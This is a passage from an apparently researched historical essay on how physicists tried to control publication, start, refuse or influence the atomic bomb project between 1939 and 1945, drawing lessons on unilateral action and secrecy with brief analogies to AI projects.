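In late May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he planned to publish. Turner had worked out that ordinary uranium-238, after absorbing a neutron in a reactor, should turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He thought of this as a way to get energy from the common form of uranium, but Szilard saw that it would spare a bomb-maker the enormous task of separating uranium-235. Turner agreed to delay the paper.

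The physicists still had no way to catch a paper whose authors had not thought to ask anyone. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting that they had made neptunium, the element that comes just before plutonium in the process Turner had described. The two had not seen any connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

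Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a friend of Szilard's, had already started to build a review system. He had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, but Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of the subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors sent him any doubtful papers, and he usually passed them to the other five members before telling the editor whether to publish. The scheme was voluntary, but within weeks the subcommittee controlled what American physicists published about fission.

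Review by editors makes a dangerous result less likely to be published, because a careless or optimistic author can no longer publish alone. Suppose each group still has a 10 percent chance of submitting a dangerous paper, but reviewers stop nine in ten of them. Each group's chance of publishing is then 1 percent. The chance that at least one group publishes falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent with 10 groups, and from over 99 percent to about 39 percent with 50. This works only if everyone uses journals that take part, and Breit benefited greatly because American physics relied on so few.

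He also told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. This dealt with the fear of losing credit and money that had troubled the French.

Neither change would have been enough without the war. As France was collapsing, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The physicists acted before anyone had run a chain reaction, let alone built a weapon, but only because of an emergency outside physics.

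### The risk to harmless work

A rule against acting alone can also stop good work. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, argues that people who defied the majority have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. On this view, conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and a general rule of deference would slow progress further. The post proposes that opponents of a particular action should have to show what harm it would do.

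Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it in the past. They suggest people may remember the brave exceptions that turned out well and forget the rest. They also think the pressure to conform may have been stronger in earlier centuries than in modern science, where researchers win prizes for being first.

According to the forum post, people should take particular care when sharing weapons technology, but the dangers in such fields are widely understood and well-meaning individuals play only a minor part. The physicists of 1939 and 1940 are a counterexample. Joliot-Curie meant no harm, Fermi and Bohr doubted there was much danger, and McMillan and Abelson did not notice it.

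Giving reviewers too much power leads them to block harmless papers. If any member of a six-person committee can block a paper, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly finding it dangerous, the committee will block 47 percent of harmless papers. Breit's subcommittee did let some papers through as innocuous. But its members could judge only the risks they could see, and physicists whose useful papers were blocked could not appeal to anyone outside without revealing the contents.

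### Did hiding the graphite result mislead Germany?

Weart thinks Fermi's silence about graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. After rejecting graphite, the Germans turned to heavy water, which is very scarce, and never obtained enough. On this account, Fermi's figure would have shown them that they had measured carbon wrongly.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this version of events, which Ord also follows. They translated the wartime German reports, recalculated the measurements, and argue that the graphite Germany could make really was unsuitable and that the Germans had good reason to give it up.

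Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, called its capture cross section. In graphite the area is a few millibarns, and a larger figure means that more neutrons are lost. They could not measure it directly, so they let neutrons spread through a block of graphite and recorded *L*, the typical distance the neutrons travelled before something absorbed them. They then calculated:

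capture cross section = 1 / (3 × *N*² × scattering cross section × *L*²)

Here *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, and the scattering cross section measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons. If physicists assume too small a value for scattering, they get too large a value for capture. American and German teams both made this mistake because they relied on the same faulty 1935 measurement.

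In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured 9.2 millibarns for the purest graphite available in quantity in Germany. With the modern scattering value, his data give 7.7. That was still much worse than any graphite Fermi used, mainly because it contained more boron, an element that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Park and colleagues give these corrected figures:

| Material | Capture cross section (millibarns) | Impurities, as the equivalent amount of boron (parts per million) |
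|---|---|---|
| German graphite, from Siemens | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Graphite from the Speer company, 1942 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Graphite made for the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | None |

Bothe also tried to find out how much of the absorption came from impurities by burning the graphite and measuring the ash. But some of the boron escaped as the graphite burned, so he attributed absorption to the carbon that the boron had caused. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and also found less boron than he expected. Szilard guessed that some of it had evaporated. In Germany the physicist Wilhelm Hanle also pointed to evaporation, and that April he reported about seven atoms of boron per million in the Siemens graphite.

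The German Army therefore knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942. It rejected graphite anyway, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement, and its steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind. The Americans found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to make a manufacturer change its process. Until then, they had seriously considered other moderators.

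The Germans would have learned less from Fermi's secret figure than Weart supposed. It was 3.0 millibarns, the same value that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, had predicted in 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi got so low a figure from commercial graphite because of errors in his method, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Still, if Fermi had published and appeared to confirm Heisenberg's prediction, the Germans might have looked for boron sooner and put more effort into removing it. After the war, a Siemens manager said the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. That would not have been enough for a reactor, since the Americans needed about 250 tons for their first.

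According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but nobody in Germany appears to have noticed. The Germans might also have missed Fermi's paper had he published it, although they had more reason to read a Nobel laureate known for his work on neutrons. The Soviet physicists did not benefit from their own result either, because they wrongly assumed that a graphite reactor would need enriched uranium.

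The secrecy may also have misled an ally. British physicists dismissed carbon too until the Americans corrected them, and Weart thinks Fermi's figure could have led them to a different approach.

Turner's paper is better evidence that Szilard's campaign withheld something useful, but the benefit in Germany lasted only about two months, until physicists there had the same idea. Withholding the paper may have mattered for longer in the Soviet Union, where physicists learned of plutonium only from spies.

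We can infer little about whether secrecy worked from Germany's failure to build a bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that the Germans might have known something of the Allied work but not believed it, or not shared it with the right people. Katja Grace wrote a long study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, but may have made little difference in the end because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard did get physicists to withhold sensitive results, but nobody can show that this changed what Germany built.

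### What Soviet physicists learned from the silence

Secrecy also drew Soviet attention to American research. In 1940, Ord writes, Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. The American programme was still small. By November 1941, the government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided sending this signal.

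Something similar happened after Hiroshima, when the US government published Smyth's history to tell scientists what they could now discuss. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, a problem in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

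The Soviet Union got far more from spies than from journals. Ord lists what they obtained:

| Date | What Soviet spies reported |
|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of the British MAUD report |
| Early 1942 | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | A reactor could run on natural uranium |
| March 1943 | Reactors make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb |
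| March 1945 | Explosives could set off a bomb by squeezing its core, a method called implosion |
| September and October 1945 | Detailed designs for the implosion bomb |

The first of these came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister with access to secret war files. So the Soviet Union had a summary of the British findings at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier. By one Soviet estimate, it obtained 10,000 typed pages in total.

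The spies also led Soviet physicists back to McMillan and Abelson's letter, which they read only in 1943, after espionage had taught them about plutonium. The letter's publication in 1940 had alarmed many physicists, but it had apparently given the Soviet programme nothing for almost three years.

A journal editor can keep a paper from reaching strangers, but colleagues who already have the information can still pass it on. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He expects the same of AI projects, even ones as closely guarded as Los Alamos.

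Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, mainly because of the institutions that grew out of it. Individual restraint led to review by journals, then to secrecy under civilian officials, and by 1943 to military secrecy. The scientists who started the process expected it to be temporary.

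## Starting a programme, refusing to join, and leaving

While Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet about fission, he was also asking governments to pay for research on it. Scientists helped to start the bomb project, and those who later turned against it could not stop it. The evidence mostly supports the view that scientists' greatest early power was to start the project, though their most famous attempt to do so may have made little difference.

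### What Einstein asked Roosevelt for

Szilard and two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) told the president that physicists would almost certainly soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. He thought bombs "much less certain". He wrote that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized.

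Einstein asked Roosevelt for much less than a programme to build a bomb. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for university experiments, partly from private donors.

Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October, after the outbreak of war had delayed it. Roosevelt replied in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein* (1939) that he had set up a board to "thoroughly investigate" the idea. The board became the Uranium Committee, under Lyman Briggs, head of the Bureau of Standards.

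The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls Einstein's letter to Roosevelt "vital". Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that it changed much. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 the committee the letter prompted had failed to convince science administrators that a bomb was worth trying to build. Wellerstein told Grace that without the letter a similar committee would probably have appeared elsewhere in the government, since the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into uranium. He concedes that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have done other war work.

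The spending figures support Wellerstein. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the three years before September 1942, less than 1 percent of the total, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Even the $15 million probably overstates what the letter achieved, because nearly all of it came more than two years after Roosevelt replied to Einstein.

Wellerstein thinks the US government deliberately exaggerated Einstein's role after the war. The government slipped the letter into many early copies of Smyth's official history. The public saw Einstein as a genius and a pacifist, so his apparent support helped justify the bomb.

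### How the British persuaded the Americans

Einstein could not tell Roosevelt how large a bomb would have to be. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated for the British government that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235 and would explode with the energy of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They described how to store the uranium safely in two pieces and how to bring the pieces together. They also proposed first separating a small amount of uranium-235 to check the estimate, which officials could fund without committing themselves to a bomb.

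Frisch and Peierls took the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the Australian head of physics at Birmingham. He passed it to Henry Tizard, a senior government adviser, who asked George Thomson to form what became the MAUD Committee. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not join the committee because they were refugees, but Thomson made them consultants.

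The committee's members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" (*MAUD Committee Report*, 1941, reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). They now thought a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. They expected 25 pounds of uranium-235 to explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, half the figure Ord quotes from the report. According to Wellerstein, British scientists thought the United States could build such a bomb fairly easily but Britain could not.

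Briggs received the British findings and locked them in his safe. Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, partly to work on radar and partly to find out why nobody had replied. According to Physics Today, most of the physicists he met thought an atomic bomb improbable, and he got no real response until he saw Ernest Lawrence in September. Oliphant discussed the findings in front of Oppenheimer, who knew nothing about the project. His instructions, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, allowed him to share information only with people already bound to secrecy. Holden (2018) concludes in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant* that he broke the rules to speed up joint work on the bomb.

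Oliphant and Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington. They most needed to persuade Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research. Ord lists Bush among those who had held the programme back. Wellerstein thinks Oliphant's visit changed Bush's mind, after which Bush took control of uranium research from Briggs's committee and turned it into a project to build a bomb. Wellerstein considers Bush probably the most important person in starting the Manhattan Project, because nobody else had both the power and the will.

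Atomic Archive gives Oliphant less credit. It says Bush and his colleague James Conant received a draft of the MAUD report through their London office in July, before Oliphant arrived, and started working on it immediately. If so, the British calculations mattered more than Oliphant's visit.

The advocates' mistakes also helped, because they made a bomb look cheaper than it was. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium rather than the estimated pound, though it would have worked with less. The MAUD Committee's estimate for the separation plant was far too low. Even in late 1942, Bush thought the project would cost $400 million, a fifth of what the government eventually spent.

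### The argument for racing Germany

Frisch and Peierls also gave an early version of the moral argument for building a bomb:

1. Germany may be developing one.
2. No shelter would protect people against it, so the best reply is to threaten to use a similar bomb.
3. It would be too late to start once Germany was known to have one.
4. So Britain should start immediately, even if it does not intend to attack with the bomb.

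They admitted they had no evidence for the first premise. They reasoned that German scientists could read the same published data, but thought it "quite possible" that nobody in Germany had seen what it implied. To find out, they suggested checking Germany's uranium mines and purchases, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

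Germany did have a military uranium project at the time. But it had foundered by mid-1942, according to Atomic Archive, and the United States had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war. Ord finds it surprising that the British and Americans spied so little on the German programme when they worked so hard to sabotage its supply of heavy water. By the time the Americans began to spend heavily, the danger that justified the spending had largely passed.

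Sabotage also weakens the second premise, since the Allies could try to prevent a German bomb as well as deter its use. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* that Norwegian commandos sank 679 kilograms of heavy water in 1944, almost a quarter of the Norwegian plant's wartime production. However, the Allies could not rely on sabotage without knowing what else Germany had, and they could not know whether the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler.

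The third premise was sounder, since making a bomb took even longer than Frisch and Peierls expected. They thought separating the uranium would take several months. But if the Americans needed years and enormous factories, Germany probably would too, so the Allied project's slow progress was a reason to worry less about Germany.

The argument also changed as more people took it up. Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the bomb in Britain and at Los Alamos, wrote in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996), "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used." Frisch and Peierls had warned that a bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might consider it unsuitable for use. But the MAUD Committee recommended it as a weapon likely to produce "decisive results in the war". The committee added a reason that did not depend on Germany, which was that the work would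 be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon.

Some critics think the race to build the bomb was a mistake. They argue that the scientists who pressed for it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the physicists knew. He also thinks a German bomb was a serious threat even in hindsight, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. He accepts that the race did some harm, because signs of American work slightly sped up the German project.

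Much of this disagreement comes from judging the decision at different dates. Let *p* be the probability that Germany will get a bomb first unless the Allies build one, *H* the harm that building one would then prevent, and *C* the harm that building one would do. Building is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is ten times *C*, *p* must be above 10 percent. A physicist in 1940 might reasonably have put *p* at 30 percent, but by the end of 1944 it was close to zero. The critics can accept that starting was reasonable in 1940 and still blame the Allies for not finding out sooner that *p* had fallen.

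Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. According to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), he called his letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. He was judging the letter in hindsight, so his regret does not show that signing it in 1939 was unreasonable. If Wellerstein is right, the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter.

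### Refusing and leaving

A few physicists refused to work on the bomb. Lise Meitner, who had worked out the basic theory of fission with her nephew Frisch, declined to join the British team at Los Alamos. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, turned down a place in the British and Canadian project. There is no sign that either refusal delayed the bomb. The theory of fission was already public, and Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the American project.

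Other people would have been harder to replace. Ord thinks the implosion bomb, the plutonium design used at Nagasaki, probably would not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, George Kistiakowsky and Teller. But even if all three had refused, the Americans would still have had the uranium bomb. It was comparatively easy to design, and making its uranium-235 mostly took money and labour.

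Rotblat had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. According to his *Rotblat Account*, Groves said over dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. In an interview quoted in Underwood (2009), *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that the size of the American effort had also convinced him that Germany could not match it. He stayed for a time in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave.

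The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that some of the conversations in it were invented. The head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

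Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. His departure did not slow the work. Because he was made to keep silent, he also could not use his departure to persuade others, although many of them had said they joined because of the German threat.

Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the theory would prove correct and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

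### Why German physicists did not build a bomb

Germany started earlier than the United States, and its military took over nuclear research in September 1939. By April 1942 a German reactor experiment was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. It could not yet sustain a chain reaction, but it showed that one was within reach. Heisenberg realized after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme, but the physicists never argued for one.

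Some of the German physicists later suggested that they had not wanted to succeed. In 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. After they heard about Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others that the project had failed because the physicists did not want it to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe that. Einstein had mentioned Weizsäcker in his letter to Roosevelt as a possible link between uranium research and the German government.

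Weizsäcker's remark is weak evidence, because it gave the physicists a flattering explanation for failing. Heisenberg's group was still trying to build a working reactor in April 1945. In 1947 Heisenberg wrote that their last experiment would have needed only a relatively small amount of extra uranium to work.

Park and colleagues reconstructed that experiment from wartime records and surviving uranium cubes, and found that Heisenberg was badly wrong. In his reactor, each generation of neutrons was only 94 percent as large as the last, so without an outside source fewer than 5 percent would have remained after 50 generations. To sustain a reaction, it would have needed about twice as much uranium, which was about 1.2 times Germany's estimated supply, and slightly more than twice as much heavy water, which was about 1.8 times the estimated supply. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany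 could not have built a working reactor during the war.

The failure can therefore be explained without assuming it was deliberate, but this does not show what the physicists wanted. They did not know in 1942 how far they would fall short, and a larger programme might have obtained more materials. The reactor finding also does not rule out a uranium-235 bomb, which needs no reactor. The physicists may have thought a bomb would take too long to affect the war, been afraid to promise one and fail, or preferred not to give Hitler one. Any of these would explain why they did not ask for a larger programme.

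The Nazi government drove out many of the people who could have helped it build a bomb. About half the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 emigrated, and Ord thinks the resulting shortage of exceptional scientists was the main reason a German bomb might have been impractical. Losing scientists on that scale could seriously weaken a programme, but some of the exiles then helped Britain and America build the bomb.

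### Why starting was easier than stopping

The bomb's advocates could fail to persuade several officials and still get a programme started. British officials, the US Army and Briggs all failed to act on what the physicists told them, but this no longer mattered once Bush backed the project.

Suppose advocates approach five officials, any of whom could start a programme, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of agreeing. As with the unilateralist's curse, one is enough, and the chance that at least one agrees is:

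1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Suppose that five teams are working on a technology, that any of them could complete it, and that opponents ask them all to stop. If each team independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Advocates with a 20 percent chance of persuading each team to start would have a 67 percent chance of persuading at least one, so they would succeed twice as often as the opponents.

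In principle, opponents of the American project also needed to persuade only one person, because a president could have stopped it alone. But that person had already committed money and reputation to it, in the middle of a war. Scientists also had less control by then. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, research scientists dominated the project until the Army took charge in 1942, and then played a supporting role in a huge construction programme.

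Before anyone has committed to a programme, a few scientists may be able to prevent or delay it by not asking for one. This works only if everyone who could make a convincing case stays quiet. In early 1939 there were already too many such people for Szilard to control. But in March 1940 Frisch and Peierls may have been the only people with a convincing argument for a small uranium bomb, because American and German physicists seem to have overlooked fast neutrons. Their silence might have delayed the American bomb until after the war. They could not have known this, and they thought silence might leave Germany as the only country with a bomb.

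## Advice and petitions inside a secret project, 1944 to 1945

Scientists who stayed on the bomb project could still try to influence how the government used the bomb, but they could discuss it only with people who were allowed to know that the project existed. Officials asked a few of them for advice. Others offered it unasked, and in July 1945 about 150 signed petitions to the president.

Officials will listen to an adviser they invited, but the adviser usually has to answer the question they chose. Scientists who volunteer advice can choose their own question, but they have to find a way to reach officials. Petitioners can show officials how many people agree with them, but this worries officials less when the petition is secret, because the public cannot see it.

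### Bohr's plan to approach Stalin

Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Allied project had come. He expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. According to Robert Oppenheimer's lectures, later printed in The New York Review of Books, Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin about joint control of atomic energy before anyone used the bomb. Bohr thought control would work only in an "open world", where no country could keep secrets that threatened the others.

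Bohr's plan depended on acting early. In a March 1945 memorandum, he warned that if the Allies waited until an arms race was well under way, their offer would look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

Bohr had remarkable access. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and Roosevelt sent an encouraging message back to Britain through Bohr. But when Bohr met Churchill, he could hardly speak because Churchill bickered with his science adviser, Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell). On 22 May Bohr sent Churchill an account of the project and its consequences, the *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). Oppenheimer knew of no reply. In late August Bohr left a long talk with Roosevelt greatly encouraged.

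The next month, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and initialled a secret note, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb and called for enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed a private approach to Stalin rather than a public announcement. If Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, as Ord believes, the president changed his mind within weeks or gave way to Churchill.

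The two leaders had not yet settled how to use the bomb. They wrote that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against Japan. A few days later Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush whether the United States should do so, or only test the bomb at home and threaten Japan with it. According to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), reproduced by Atomic Archive, he told Roosevelt that the question needed careful discussion but could wait "for quite a time", and Roosevelt agreed.

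That was almost ten months before the Trinity test, and it may have been the best chance any scientist had to influence the decision. The president had raised the question himself, and Bush did not pursue it. Bush was worried that Roosevelt was making post-war policy without proper advice, but did not think it was his job to give it. On 30 September he and James Conant did warn the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, about a global arms race and told him that preventing one would require international inspection. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) summarizes their memorandum. Stimson therefore heard much of Bohr's case from men he already trusted, although Bohr never managed to see him.

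When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park note. Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it, which arrived with a covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

Szilard had also been trying to reach Roosevelt. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum that warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, suggested delaying the bomb's use and asked for a cabinet-level committee that would hear from scientists. Einstein wrote a letter introducing Szilard, who could not tell him what the memorandum was about because the project was secret. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but the president died before then.

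Szilard knew many people who could reach Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Harry Truman. In *Reminiscences*, he recalled reasoning that such a large project must employ someone from Kansas City, where Truman had political connections. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary sent him to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, a former senior official who then held no post. Szilard did not know that Truman was about to make Byrnes secretary of state.

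Szilard told Byrnes that using the bomb, or even testing it, would reveal that it existed and might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, the Soviet Union had no uranium. Szilard thought it almost certainly had low-grade ore, which would be enough. Byrnes also asked how the government could get Congress to fund atomic research if it had nothing to show for the two billion dollars already spent. He thought a display of American military power might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in eastern Europe. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted". Both men expected the bomb to affect Soviet behaviour, but they disagreed about whether to use it.

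Szilard later accepted part of Byrnes's argument. He came to think that keeping the bomb secret while officials worked out a policy would have been useless, because "the government will not formulate a policy unless it is under pressure". This is a notable concession to the view that governments respond only after a technology is deployed, because Szilard had tried harder than almost anyone to influence the bomb early.

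On his way home Szilard stopped in Washington and told Oppenheimer that it would be a serious mistake to use the bomb on Japanese cities. Oppenheimer disagreed. He thought the Soviets would understand if the Americans told them before using it. Szilard answered, "They'll understand it only too well."

### What the Interim Committee had already decided

Oppenheimer was in Washington to advise the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up in May with Truman's approval. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), the committee's official task was to study temporary wartime controls on atomic energy and later publicity. Its members included Bush, Conant and Truman's representative, Byrnes. Four physicists formed its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab)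 in Chicago.

On 31 May, the committee discussed which target would have the greatest psychological effect. The notes that Burr summarizes record agreement that the best target would be an important arms factory with many employees, whose homes stood close by. The next day, the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed his staff in Chicago on 2 June, so most of the scientists there began to organize their objections only after the committee had reached its conclusion.

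### The Franck Report

The Army was furious about the visit to Byrnes, and Groves accused Szilard of a grave breach of security. By Szilard's account, Compton tried to calm things down by appointing a committee of Met Lab scientists to consider whether and how to use the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, chaired the committee, and Szilard was one of its seven members. The committee finished its work on 11 June.

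*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, was very likely to have uranium. A larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because an enemy could strike first and American industry was crowded into a few cities. The only real protection was an international agreement, and the main obstacle to one was mistrust. If the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack, other countries would find it hard to believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons.

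They therefore proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

Franck's committee also thought that if an agreement on control was unlikely, the United States should put off even a demonstration. Rivals who had to guess whether a bomb would work would start later, and the American lead would grow. So the committee opposed an early surprise attack whether or not control was possible. It admitted that the United States might lose its lead by waiting if the public would not pay for more research without a demonstration, a concern Byrnes shared.

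The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that other countries might take three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The report was much less accurate about the bomb's power, predicting a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years. The Trinity test produced slightly more than that five weeks later. This mistake weakened the report's case, because it had argued that the first bombs would be too small and inefficient to be sure of breaking Japan's will to fight. Secrecy between laboratories may have contributed to the mistake.

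Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save, and that if the bomb were not used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

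The museum says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but Yoshida and von Hippel (2016) write in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* that he responded to it by asking the Scientific Panel for its opinion.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

The Panel replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). In the best-known passage, its members wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also reported that their colleagues disagreed among themselves about this, and wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems the bomb created.

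Yoshida and von Hippel point out that the Panel was answering a different question from Franck's. Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to the allies to make arms control possible, while the Panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Franck's proposal could have been a good one even if a demonstration would not have made Japan surrender.

Yoshida and von Hippel also examine whether a demonstration could have helped end the war with Japan. A bomb could have exploded at night over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres wide, without damaging anything on land. But the fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have lit up the sky and left burned and fallen trees across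 an area 3 kilometres wide. They think this might "possibly" have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities. They are more doubtful that sparing the cities would have prevented an arms race with Stalin.

The Panel also made a less well-known recommendation, that the government tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite their suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted the Panel's view on military use. But it concluded only that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon at his coming meeting with Stalin, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. At Potsdam in July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and casually told him that the United States had a powerful new weapon. So even the government's chosen advisers had little effect when they asked for more than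 officials already intended to do.

### Szilard's two petitions

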